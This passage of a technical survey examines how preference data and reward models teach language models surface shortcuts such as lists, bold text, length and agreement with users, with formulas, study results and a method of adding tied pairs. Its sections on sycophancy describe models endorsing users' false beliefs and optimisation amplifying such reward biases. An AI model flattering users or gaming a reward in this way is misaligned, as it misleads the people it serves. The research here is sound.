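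The study's best-known experiment shows how few examples are enough. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of UltraFeedback with every example containing bold text or lists removed. A reward model trained on these data preferred lists in 51% of edited pairs and bold text in 57.5%. They then added pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected response did not:

- With list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% it reached 77.5%.
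- With bold pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, the preference for bold text rose to 61%. At 0.7% it reached 88%.

Since the base set had about 71,600 pairs, 0.7% is roughly 500 pairs.

So few pairs are enough because, in the log-linear model, a pair in which neither response has a list contributes nothing to the weight on lists. The added pairs were less than 1% of the data, but they were the only evidence about lists, and all of them favoured the response with a list. The experiment shows that deleting a format from the training data leaves a reward model very easy to bias. The same 500 pairs might not have the same effect in ordinary data, where thousands of other pairs contain lists and many of those favour the response without one.

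Whether a preference for lists is a fault depends on the reader. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response in a Skywork pair had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of edited pairs, but they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate for any cue, so most people apparently liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. When only one response had jargon, annotators had chosen it just 54.4% of the time, so a slight imbalance in the data may have become a much stronger preference in the model.

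### Agreement with the user

A model can learn to favour length and particular formats even when every label is correct. When the cue is agreement with the user, some of the labels favour the worse response. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define *sycophancy* as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied, and trace it to the raters.

Shapira and colleagues discuss two reasons why raters might reward sycophancy. First, a rater who does not share the user's belief may still find an agreeing answer more supportive or less embarrassing for the user. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who controlled for truthfulness and other qualities and found that raters still favoured responses matching the user's views. Second, the rater may hold the same false belief as the user. If so, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the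 prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, but Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach a reward model to favour agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and data are unlimited, the average reward for agreement exceeds the average reward for correction exactly when

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right] > 0$$

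where $y_1$ is a randomly drawn answer that agrees with the user and $y_0$ one that corrects the user. The quantity is an average of log-odds, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to nine out of ten possible corrections, but only by 60% to 40%, and prefer the tenth correction 99% of the time. Agreement wins most comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.09, and the reward model will on average score corrections slightly higher. A clear and tactful correction can thus do a lot to offset the raters' bias.

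Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to endorse the user's error in 64 answers and correct it in another 64, then scored all the answers with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but training a language model on these scores would encourage it to repeat the user's mistake on the rest. Because the model wrote the two sets of answers under different instructions, they may also have differed in tone or length.

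Flattery has a milder effect when the answer doesn't endorse a false belief. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added praise and enthusiastic agreement to answers, people and reward models each preferred the flattering version about half the time. The commercial language-model judges preferred it in roughly 75–85% of cases. Developers who replace human raters with a language model may therefore get more flattery in their preference data.

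### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A small preference in a reward model can become a large change in behaviour, because training against the reward multiplies it. Shapira and colleagues derive the size of the change for the ideal solution of the RLHF objective. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with a user's false belief. In the notation of the earlier sections, where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker KL penalty, optimisation changes this probability by

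$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}, \qquad m_a = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid A=a\big]$$

Here $A=1$ for answers that agree and $A=0$ for answers that correct. Agreement increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

In a hypothetical case, the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.2 higher than every correcting one. This corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer only 55% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. A model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would then agree with 65%, or with 93% if $\beta = 0.05$.

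The factor $p(1-p)$ limits this effect when the reference model almost always gives the same answer. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same reward with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the rate to just 0.7%.

Optimisation magnifies rewards for real quality in the same way, so a bias does not necessarily outweigh quality. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can usually change its format more easily than it can improve its content. The formula supports their point, because it only reweights responses that the reference model already produces. Answers with bullet points are common among those responses, and much better answers may be rare.

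A reward model that scores agreement below correction on average can still increase agreement under strong optimisation. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. The average score for agreement is only 0.03. With $\beta = 1$, training reduces agreement, since $m_1$ (agreement) is about 1.2 and $m_0$ (correction) is about 1.6. With $\beta = 0.5$, the values are about 5.0 and 2.7, and training increases agreement because the rare high-scoring answers now account for most of $m_1$.

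*Best-of-$N$ sampling* also optimises against a reward model, but without any training, by generating $N$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. When Shapira and colleagues applied it, sycophancy rose with $N$ on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some of this result follows from the method, because reward scores both defined the groups and selected the responses. However, the scores that defined the groups came from a different model's answers, so the bias did carry over from one model to another. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned model.

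Unlike RLHF, DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons does not train the language model to produce responses that a separate reward model scores highly. The language model learns only from the recorded pairs, and no stage of training rewards it for inventing a longer or more flattering answer than any of them contains. DPO can still reinforce a cue in the pairs, so in practice the two methods differ mostly in which responses they train on.

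Many developers combine the two methods by using a reward model to label pairs for DPO. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination, so their results concern DPO with a biased reward model, not DPO on human labels. The language model generated five responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest rewards formed the pair. This selection can strengthen a cue considerably. If the five responses were equally good, each had an even chance of containing a list, and the reward model scored lists slightly higher, then for 94% of prompts the chosen response would contain a list and the rejected one would not.

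Training Llama 3 8B in this way increased its use of bold text and lists with all four reward models that Zhang and colleagues tried. The increase occurred even with the reward model whose training data contained neither format.

*Online* methods, which generate and score new responses during training, had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 each, with the updated model writing the responses for the next round. After its first round, the three-round model used bold text and lists about as much as the one-round model did at the end of training, and its use of them kept rising. A model trained with PPO also ended up using both more than the one-round model did.

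The experiment shows that common online recipes exploit a biased reward model more strongly, but new responses are probably not the only reason. The online version of DPO replaced its reference model after every round, which let it drift further from the original model. PPO began with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, so its penalty was much weaker. The experiment does not separate the effect of new responses from that of a looser constraint.

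### High accuracy alongside failures on conflict pairs

A model that relies on a surface cue typically ranks familiar pairs well and conflict pairs badly. This gap is evidence of a shortcut only if the target value has the same distribution in both sets, since a model may also fail on conflict pairs because they are harder.

Results on RM-Bench, which varies both the style and the substance of responses, fit this pattern. The widely used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 89.0% of easy pairs correctly, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard pairs. RM-Mistral-7B fell from 88.6% on easy pairs to 34.9% on hard ones. Of the 12 existing reward models that Ye and colleagues list, nine scored below 50% on the hard pairs. Difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, the rate for guessing, so a rate of 35% means that something about the worse responses raises their scores. Ye and colleagues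 found that a standard reward model's scores on this benchmark correlated strongly with length, and less strongly with tone and sycophancy.

An overall average would hide this because it mixes the two kinds of pair in whatever proportion the test set contains. A developer who suspects a particular cue can report accuracy separately for test pairs where the cue favours the better response, pairs where it favours the worse one, and pairs where it favours neither. If few natural pairs have a cue that favours the worse response, the developer can create more by editing responses.

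### Intended and unintended features in one reward model

Another approach is to estimate how much a reward model pays for each feature. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for hh-rlhf, a dataset of 160,800 preference pairs that Anthropic released to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. They call these two values *target features*. Another 17 features, including eloquence and positive tone, are *spoiler features*, which a reward model might learn by accident. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for all 19. The researchers then fitted the regression

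$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_k b_k f_k(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

in which $f_k$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_x$ absorbs whatever is specific to the prompt. The coefficient $b_k$ is the feature's *imprint*, the extra reward that goes with it when the other labelled features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on three datasets and the other on the same three plus hh-rlhf. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. On these measures, training on hh-rlhf strengthened harmlessness, an intended feature, and weakened but did not remove eloquence, an unintended one.

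The second model ranked 26% of the hh-rlhf pairs against the human label, even though it was trained on them. This includes 8% of pairs that the first model had ranked correctly. Many of the errors may come from doubtful human labels. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels gave no reason to prefer either response. In the rest, they agreed with the human choice 86% of the time where both reward models had been right, but only 34% where both had been wrong. So the rate of disagreement with the human labels does not measure how much the model relies on shortcuts.

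Rewriting the responses provides a more direct test. The researchers had another language model reword 1% of the pairs, and analysed those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points, to 71%. Positive tone had a modest effect, and was the only style feature they examined whose effect was statistically significant. The odds that a correct ranking would become wrong rose by 13% when the chosen response lost its positive tone, and by 12% when the rejected response gained one.

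### Benchmark scores and social bias

A reward model that scores higher on a standard benchmark does not necessarily have fewer unwanted preferences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compares 24 models' scores on RewardBench, which tests chat, safety and reasoning, with their behaviour on tests of social judgement and stereotypes. RewardBench scores correlated strongly with accuracy on questions about safety, ethics and social norms (0.80), but hardly at all with the size of a model's gender bias (−0.09).

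Models with higher benchmark scores were, however, more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52). These correlations largely disappeared among models built on the same base model, so the choice of base model may matter more than whatever the benchmark measures.

In the stereotype test, the reward model scores a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short context. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the stereotype in about 51% of pairs overall because opposite preferences on different topics nearly cancelled out. It preferred the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, but the anti-stereotype in 57% of the pairs about race and 60% of those about religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

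Two tests for the same bias can also give conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in sentences about people at work, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models the researchers studied in detail.

Avoiding stereotypes may work as a surface cue. InternLM2-7B was the only one of those five models that clearly preferred anti-stereotypical continuations overall. Given a relevant but stereotypical sentence and an irrelevant one, it chose the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time, whereas the other four chose the relevant sentence in 87–95% of pairs. But when the prompt explicitly told it to continue the text, InternLM2-7B chose the relevant sentence about 87% of the time, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypical continuations reversed.

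## How the mix of training examples changes what is learned

By choosing the prompts, who writes the responses and who compares them, the people who assemble a preference dataset decide, often unintentionally, how well a surface cue predicts the chosen response. In the care-home calculation, the simplified loss starts to favour custom in mild conflicts once custom and protection agree in about 89% of pairs. Experiments that vary the data find different thresholds, and some find no effect.

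### The same level of confounding under three training methods

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025 workshop paper) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation). KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, not from pairs. The researchers built synthetic tasks in mathematical reasoning, instruction following and answering questions from a document, and set the spurious correlation in the training data at either 10% or 90%.

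The researchers used two kinds of artefact. In *feature ambiguity*, an irrelevant feature accompanies the correct answer, so either the feature or the answer's correctness could explain the label. In *distributional narrowness*, the training examples cover only a narrow part of the task.

The higher level often made the models worse, but not always. No method was best on every task. DPO and KTO held up relatively well in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on the more complex tasks that depend on a lot of context.

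Testing only two proportions of examples with the artefact can show that the mix matters, but not the proportion at which the damage begins. The same proportion may also affect training methods differently. Supervised fine-tuning makes everything in a target answer more likely, including the artefact, while DPO learns only from differences between the chosen and rejected responses. If 90% of chosen responses contain a stock phrase, the data are heavily confounded for supervised fine-tuning, but they may be harmless for DPO if 90% of rejected responses also contain it.

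### Where a correlation begins to matter

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the correlation in smaller steps, using reinforcement learning on tasks rather than preference training. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code and received a reward whenever its final answer was correct.

The training set contained 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where Python is more useful. The researchers added a cue to every factual question, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index. After training, they gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched.

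With the index label, the model searched on 40.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without, so checking only the final answers would have given little sign of the change in searching.

Yang and colleagues varied how reliably another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, indicated a search question. At 100%, the cue appeared only on factual questions. At 50%, it appeared equally often on both kinds of question, so it did not indicate which kind a question was.

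| Share of cue-bearing training examples that were search questions | Extra searches caused by the cue, DeepMath (harder problems) | Extra searches caused by the cue, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely vanishes below 80%, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a possible threshold. But each row comes from a single short training run, and this is the only cue they tested at different strengths. The small values at the bottom of the table are close to those they measured in a model trained without any cue. Above 80%, the first 10% of counterexamples nearly halved the effect on the test with harder problems but barely changed it on the test with easier ones.

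A strong correlation was not enough to produce a shortcut. When the researchers attached programming cues, such as the header of a code notebook, to all the mathematics problems, the model did not start running needless Python on factual questions. They attribute this to *task competence*. During training, the model learned to use search well, and its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. It made no such progress with Python, and its accuracy in mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

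To test whether the programming cues were just weaker, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues. Search cues on mathematics problems still produced no meaningful increase in needless Python. On factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, programming cues raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2 for search cues. Matching the cue's meaning to the tool therefore made the shortcut much stronger. This fits the earlier evidence on availability, since the model had probably linked web indexes with searching long before this training.

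The evidence that competence matters is less direct. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to reward, so a model may not learn to associate a cue with using the tool when doing so brings no improvement. But the researchers never varied competence itself, for example by training the model on mathematics until it improved, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

The cue was also in the prompt, which both responses in a preference pair would share. In DPO, such a cue can matter only in combination with something that differs between the responses, such as a decision to search. The 80% figure therefore can't be converted into a safe share of conflict pairs.

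### When the same two models write every response

Developers often build preference data by collecting responses from many language models and using another model to judge them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) supports a cheaper method, in which a larger and a smaller model both answer every prompt and the larger model's answer is always treated as the chosen one. Even a weak chosen response can improve the trained model, because the two responses still differ in quality.

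Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two models differ in their habits as well as in quality. Let $p_f$ be the share of a model's responses that have some surface feature $f$, such as bold text. If the two models write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature predicts the label with accuracy

$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|\,p_f(\text{larger}) - p_f(\text{smaller})\,\big|$$

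Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A rule that prefers the answer with bold text, and guesses when both or neither use it, correctly picks the larger model's answer 75% of the time. Collecting more answers from the same two models won't lower this figure.

An overall average can also hide a shortcut. If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of mathematics answers and 10% of programming answers, and the smaller model does the reverse, each averages 50% over an equal mix of the two subjects. A model that can tell mathematics from programming can still use bold text to predict 90% of the labels in each subject.

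When answers come from a pool of models and are judged on quality, each model's answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. The difference in a surface feature between the chosen and rejected answers then varies from pair to pair, and it averages zero if the feature is unrelated to quality. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, pooling does not remove the link between length and quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that even a zero average can leave correlation leakage.

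To measure the traces, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of a dataset made for OLMo 2, an open language model, and generated new answers with five pairs of models. The chosen answer was longer in 87% of cases with a pair from the Gemma family and in about 82% with two pairs from the Qwen family, compared with 55% in the original dataset, which was built using many models and a judge.

Two OLMo pairs showed no such preference for length, but the researchers examined one further and found a recognisable style. They described each answer to a GSM8K problem by 11 formatting features, including bullet points and ways of marking the final answer, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. The classifier scored 83% for one pair and 100% for another, which was included as an extreme case. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a random chosen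 answer above a random rejected one, so guessing would score 50%.

The training curves suggest that models exploited such traces. *Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs in which DPO's implicit reward ranks the chosen response higher. It was about 27% higher with a single pair of models than with the original data, and the margins were larger. Performance on outside benchmarks nevertheless improved less, or fell, so a developer watching only the training curves would have picked the worse dataset.

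This pattern is only suggestive, because a larger difference in real quality would also make pairs easier to rank. Curci and colleagues assume that this difference was the same in both datasets, even though different models wrote the answers. They did not test the explanation directly by removing the stylistic features and training again. They argue that nobody could list all the relevant features of such a varied dataset in advance.

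Instead, they increased the number of models without adding a judge. The table shows the average change in benchmark scores, in percentage points, for four trained models:

| Trained model | Original data: many models and a judge | One pair of models (average of five pairs) | Seven models mixed, no judge | Nine models mixed, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
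| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The nine-model mixture beat the single-pair average for three of the four models, and Curci and colleagues treat this result as their main evidence for diversity. But the mixture used mostly new models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark performance, so diversity was not the only thing that changed. The seven-model mixture is a cleaner comparison because all seven models had already appeared in the single pairs. Its gains over the single-pair average were smaller, at most 0.39 points, and it did slightly worse than that average for Qwen1.5-4B.

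Part of the reason may be that neither mixture broke the link between writer and label. In the nine-model version, the chosen answer always came from the higher tier. A model that could recognise the tier from the style could still predict every label, although it would have to learn nine styles instead of two. A judge breaks this link by sometimes preferring the weaker model's answer. It also corrects labels when the weaker model happened to do better, so the advantage of the original data may come from better labels as well as from weaker stylistic traces.

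For Mistral-7B, the Gemma pair alone gave a gain of 0.80 points, more than the original data did. Answer length does not explain which pairs did badly. The Qwen pairs, which had longer chosen answers, gave the smallest average gains across these four models, but they were the best of the five pairs for OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the prompts were designed for.

Varied subject matter can help in the same way as varied writers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) illustrates this with a puzzle where a reward model must pick the odd one out of five foods. When every training puzzle contained four fruits and one other food, "choose whatever is not a fruit" worked as well as the intended rule. Reward models trained on one category in this way often did no better on other categories than the 20% expected from guessing, probably because they had learned the narrower rule. Unlike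 more fruit puzzles, puzzles built around vegetables or sauces would have helped, because the fruit rule fails on them.

The same risk arises if the care-home developer uses one model to write all the protective answers and another to write all the harmful ones. Even if custom played no part in the data, the protective answer in every pair would show the first model's writing patterns.

### When the raters come from one country

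People who compare responses also have habits and tastes. Researchers at Stanford University ran a small exploratory experiment to test whether raters' nationality detectably affects a model trained on everyday conversations. They used ratings from PRISM, a dataset that records where its raters live, and excluded conversations meant to discuss values or controversial subjects. They built about 600 preference pairs each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on each country's pairs.

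The researchers looked for stylistic traces by measuring 22 features in 290 answers from the American and British models to 30 neutral prompts. Three features differed reliably by their criterion. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. The differences were small, and with 22 features tested at the 95% level, about one should pass by chance. A classifier using all 22 features identified the right model 52.7% of the time, with a spread of nearly 10 points between test rounds, so it was not detectably better than guessing.

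The researchers also compared the models' answers with national survey results on 2,556 questions about subjects such as religion and the environment. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all four models scored about 0.74 for American and British opinion and between 0.70 and 0.72 for Chilean and Mexican opinion. No model was reliably better at matching its own country's opinions.

The estimated advantages were slightly positive for the American and British models and slightly negative for the other two. This pattern would appear even if training had no effect, because every model started out closer to American and British opinion, and the measure subtracts a model's match with the other three countries from its match with its own country.

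The null result may be partly because the pairs contained almost nothing about the survey topics. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) found a similar result with the Starling reward model. Starling's ranking of countries resembled American public opinion, but the language model trained with it still ranked countries much as its base model did. The paper's explanation is that a reward cannot steer a model on questions that never come up in training.

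National differences in the ratings may also be small. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapted reward models to PRISM raters in seven countries, including Chile and Mexico. A single global reward model predicted the raters' choices with 62.55% average accuracy, and the best adapted version reached 63.01%. Raters in these countries may mostly like the same responses, or their ratings may be too noisy to reveal the differences.

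Preference labels can pass on a rater's unrelated tastes under other conditions. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), the judge was a language model with a hidden preference for a particular animal. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on the judge's labels increased the trained model's preference for that animal relative to a control, and swapping the labels reduced it. In some cases, a second round of training strengthened the effect. The contrast with the Stanford experiment could be partly because a single judge applies its bias to every pair, whereas people from one country disagree with one another. The Stanford experiment was also unlikely to detect a weak effect, because it used only 600 pairs per country and one very small model.

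### How many conflict pairs, and of what kind

The share of conflicting examples that changed what a model learned varied widely across these and earlier experiments. In the voyage experiment, 2% was enough to overturn a preference from midtraining. In the tool-use experiment, 30% removed the shortcut but 20% did not. The model that had learned to defend local customs recovered when request examples made up about 40% of its training data. The experiments differed in their training methods, cues and models' starting preferences, so there is no reason to expect the same share to work in all of them.

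Even with everything else fixed, the required share depends on the quality of the labels. Suppose that annotators in the care-home example reverse some labels at random and that the model reaches the minimum of the exact loss. The model then prefers protection in mild conflicts only if conflict pairs exceed the following share of the data:

| Labels reversed at random | Share of conflict pairs needed |
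|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 9.6% |

As the labels approach pure chance, the figure approaches the 11% given by the simplified loss. Cleaner labels can therefore partly replace conflict pairs. The table was calculated on the assumption that labelling errors don't depend on which answer is customary. If annotators tend to favour the customary answer, their mistakes fall mainly on the conflict pairs, so the pairs the developer needs become less useful.

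The required share of conflict pairs also depends on how serious the situations in them are. The 11% figure applies when conflicts are as common in mild cases as in serious ones. If every conflict is a serious case, such as heavy bleeding, the share must reach about 17% before training on the simplified loss resolves mild conflicts correctly. If every conflict is mild, about 9% is enough. A small weight on protection is sufficient to rank an obvious emergency correctly, so emergencies do little to raise that weight. A developer with a limited budget should therefore write conflict pairs in which the protective answer is only moderately better, provided annotators can still label them reliably.

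A dataset made up almost entirely of conflict pairs would teach the model to avoid customary procedure, because departing from it would then predict the chosen response as well as following it did before.

Conflict pairs can also introduce a cue of their own. If a separate team writes them, or one model generates them all, they may share a phrase or format that the ordinary pairs lack. The model could then learn to depart from its usual behaviour whenever that phrase or format appears. Using the same writers and range of subjects for both kinds of pair makes this less likely.

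In the theory of Moya and colleagues, adding pairs from the same source does not reduce reliance on a cue, but a larger set can include more varied departures from the procedure at the same percentage. If 1 per cent of 1,000 pairs are departures, all 10 might concern a nurse who doesn't answer the phone, and a model could treat them as a single exception. In a set of 100,000, the same percentage gives 1,000 pairs, enough to cover many different reasons for departing from the procedure.

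A developer can estimate the share of conflict pairs by reading a random sample. If 5% of the pairs are conflicts, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points. The developer has to find how many more to add by trial, using the intended model and training method. In the most informative trial, the developer would keep the total number of pairs fixed, vary the share of conflicts, repeat each training run with several random seeds, and test the results on new conflict pairs from situations absent from the training data.

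## Adding equal-value pairs and other data to break the correlation

Developers can write conflict pairs only for cues they have already noticed. Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in surface cues, such as a short answer and a padded version of it. In *tie training*, the developer picks the winner of each tie at random, or enters the pair twice with opposite labels, and mixes the ties with the ordinary preference pairs. The loss function stays the same.

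### Why random labels have an effect

Labels from a coin flip seem to contain no information, but the loss responds to them. Let $z$ be the model's margin on a tie, meaning how strongly it prefers one response. The two responses have the same value, so the whole margin comes from the cues. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss and its slope are

$$\ell(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-z), \qquad \ell'(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{z}{2}\right)$$

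The average loss is lowest at $z = 0$, where the model has no preference. Suppose the model favours the customary response by a margin of 2. The gradient pushes the margin down with a strength of 0.88 when the coin picks the other response, and up with a strength of 0.12 when it picks the customary one. The average is a downward push of 0.38. The pushes are unequal because the loss is convex, so a confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than a confident right one lowers it.

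Because the two responses in a tie protect the resident equally well, only changes to the cue weights can reduce the margin between them. However, the margin in a single tie is zero whenever the effects of its cues cancel. If the padded response in every tie were also the more formal one, a model could reach a zero margin by rewarding length and penalising formality. The ties therefore need to combine cues in different ways.

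### What the theorems guarantee

Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture. In the linearised theory, balanced labels give the ties an average feature difference of zero, and their matrix $\Sigma^{\mathrm{tie}}$ has entries only for the cues. The optimum now satisfies

$$\Sigma^{\mathrm{mix}}\,\tilde\theta^\star_{\mathrm{mix}} = \alpha\cdot\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma^{\mathrm{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma^{\mathrm{tie}} + \alpha\,\Sigma$$

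With one value feature and one cue, and with $\sigma^2$ for the mean squared cue difference in the ties, the cue's weight is

$$\tilde\theta^\star_{s,\mathrm{mix}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\big(\Sigma_{ss} + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\sigma^2\big) - \Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

Ties leave the numerator unchanged, so mean bias and correlation leakage both remain. The ties only enlarge the denominator, so adding more of them moves the cue's weight closer to zero but never changes its sign.

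Theorem 6.2 extends this to many features. Its first part states that

$$\big\|\tilde\theta^\star_{s,\mathrm{mix}}\big\|_{\Sigma^{\mathrm{mix}}_{ss}} \le \big\|\tilde\theta^\star_{s}\big\|_{\Sigma_{ss}}, \qquad \|v\|_A = \sqrt{v^\top A v}$$

so the cue weights, measured by how much they move the margin, do not grow. They shrink strictly if the ties vary the cues that the model relies on. The second part limits how much a change in the cues can alter the average margin in use, provided that the value features keep their averages. With a single cue, the change is never larger than it would be without ties. The third part gives a finite-sample bound for a model trained on the mixture.

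Corollary 6.3 gives the size of the reduction in a symmetrical case, where the cues vary independently and equally, with mean squared difference $\lambda_0$ in the ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in the ties:

$$\frac{\|\tilde\theta^\star_{s,\mathrm{mix}}\|}{\|\tilde\theta^\star_{s}\|} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

If a quarter of the data are ties and $\sigma^2 = \lambda_0$, the cue weights fall to at most 75% of their former size. If $\sigma^2$ is five times as large, they fall to at most 38%. Ties therefore reduce the cue weights more when the paired responses differ strongly in the cues.

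The theorem keeps the conditions of the earlier deployment bound, including small margins, and adds a stability assumption that Moya and colleagues state in an appendix. The single-cue formula shows the shrinkage without that assumption. With several cues, reducing one weight can raise another. For example, if length and bullet points usually occur together and the ties vary only length, training can shift weight from length to bullet points and leave much of the shortcut in place.

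### The care-home example with ties

In the care-home example, the two responses in a tie protect the resident equally well, but only one follows the customary procedure. The table shows the linearised optimum when custom and protection agree in 95% of the ordinary pairs, with weights in units of $2/\beta$ as before.

| Share of ties in the data | Value weight | Convention weight | Score in a mild conflict | Score in a serious conflict |
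|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 | 0.51 | −0.30 | +0.14 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.39 | −0.13 | +0.39 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.04 | +0.65 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.13 | +0.22 | +0.92 |

With 25% ties, the model prefers the protective response in both mild and serious conflicts, so it ranks every ordinary pair correctly regardless of how often custom is right. It begins to prefer the protective response in mild conflicts at about 21% ties. If custom and protection agreed in 99% of the ordinary pairs, this change would require about 31% ties.

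The weight on protection rises even though the ties contain no information about it. Once the model relies less on custom, protection has to account for more of the ordinary labels. Some ordinary pairs have to remain in the data, because the model could not learn from ties alone that protecting the resident is good.

Ties also help under the exact loss. With 5% of the labels reversed at random, making 25% of the data ties raises the weight on protection from 1.00 to about 1.35 and lowers the weight on custom from 1.08 to about 0.34 (all multiplied by $\beta$). With perfect labels and indefinite training, the weight on custom levels off if there are no ties, but any share of ties eventually brings it back towards zero.

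### Tests on neural networks and a small language model

In experiments with linear models, Moya and colleagues found that the reduction in cue weights matched Corollary 6.3. They then tested tie training on a neural network that did not receive the cues as separate inputs. They generated value features and cues, mixed them with a random nonlinear function, and used DPO to train the network on the mixed inputs.

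When the correlation was reversed, so that the cues favoured the worse response, a network trained on ordinary pairs was right only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When equal-value pairs (ties) made up 25% of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once the training set contained 32,000 pairs. Ties made little visible difference in small training sets, where random variation in the sample caused most of the error.

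The network still used the cues after tie training. Its accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher when the cues favoured the better response than when they opposed it, down from about 70 points without tie training.

In a text experiment, the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Irrelevant details, including the building's age and the size of the lobby, had a 0.99 correlation with value in the training data. In the versions trained with ties, about 30% of the data were ties. *Informative* ties paired hotels of nearly equal value whose irrelevant details differed greatly, while in *non-informative* ties those details differed little.

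| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
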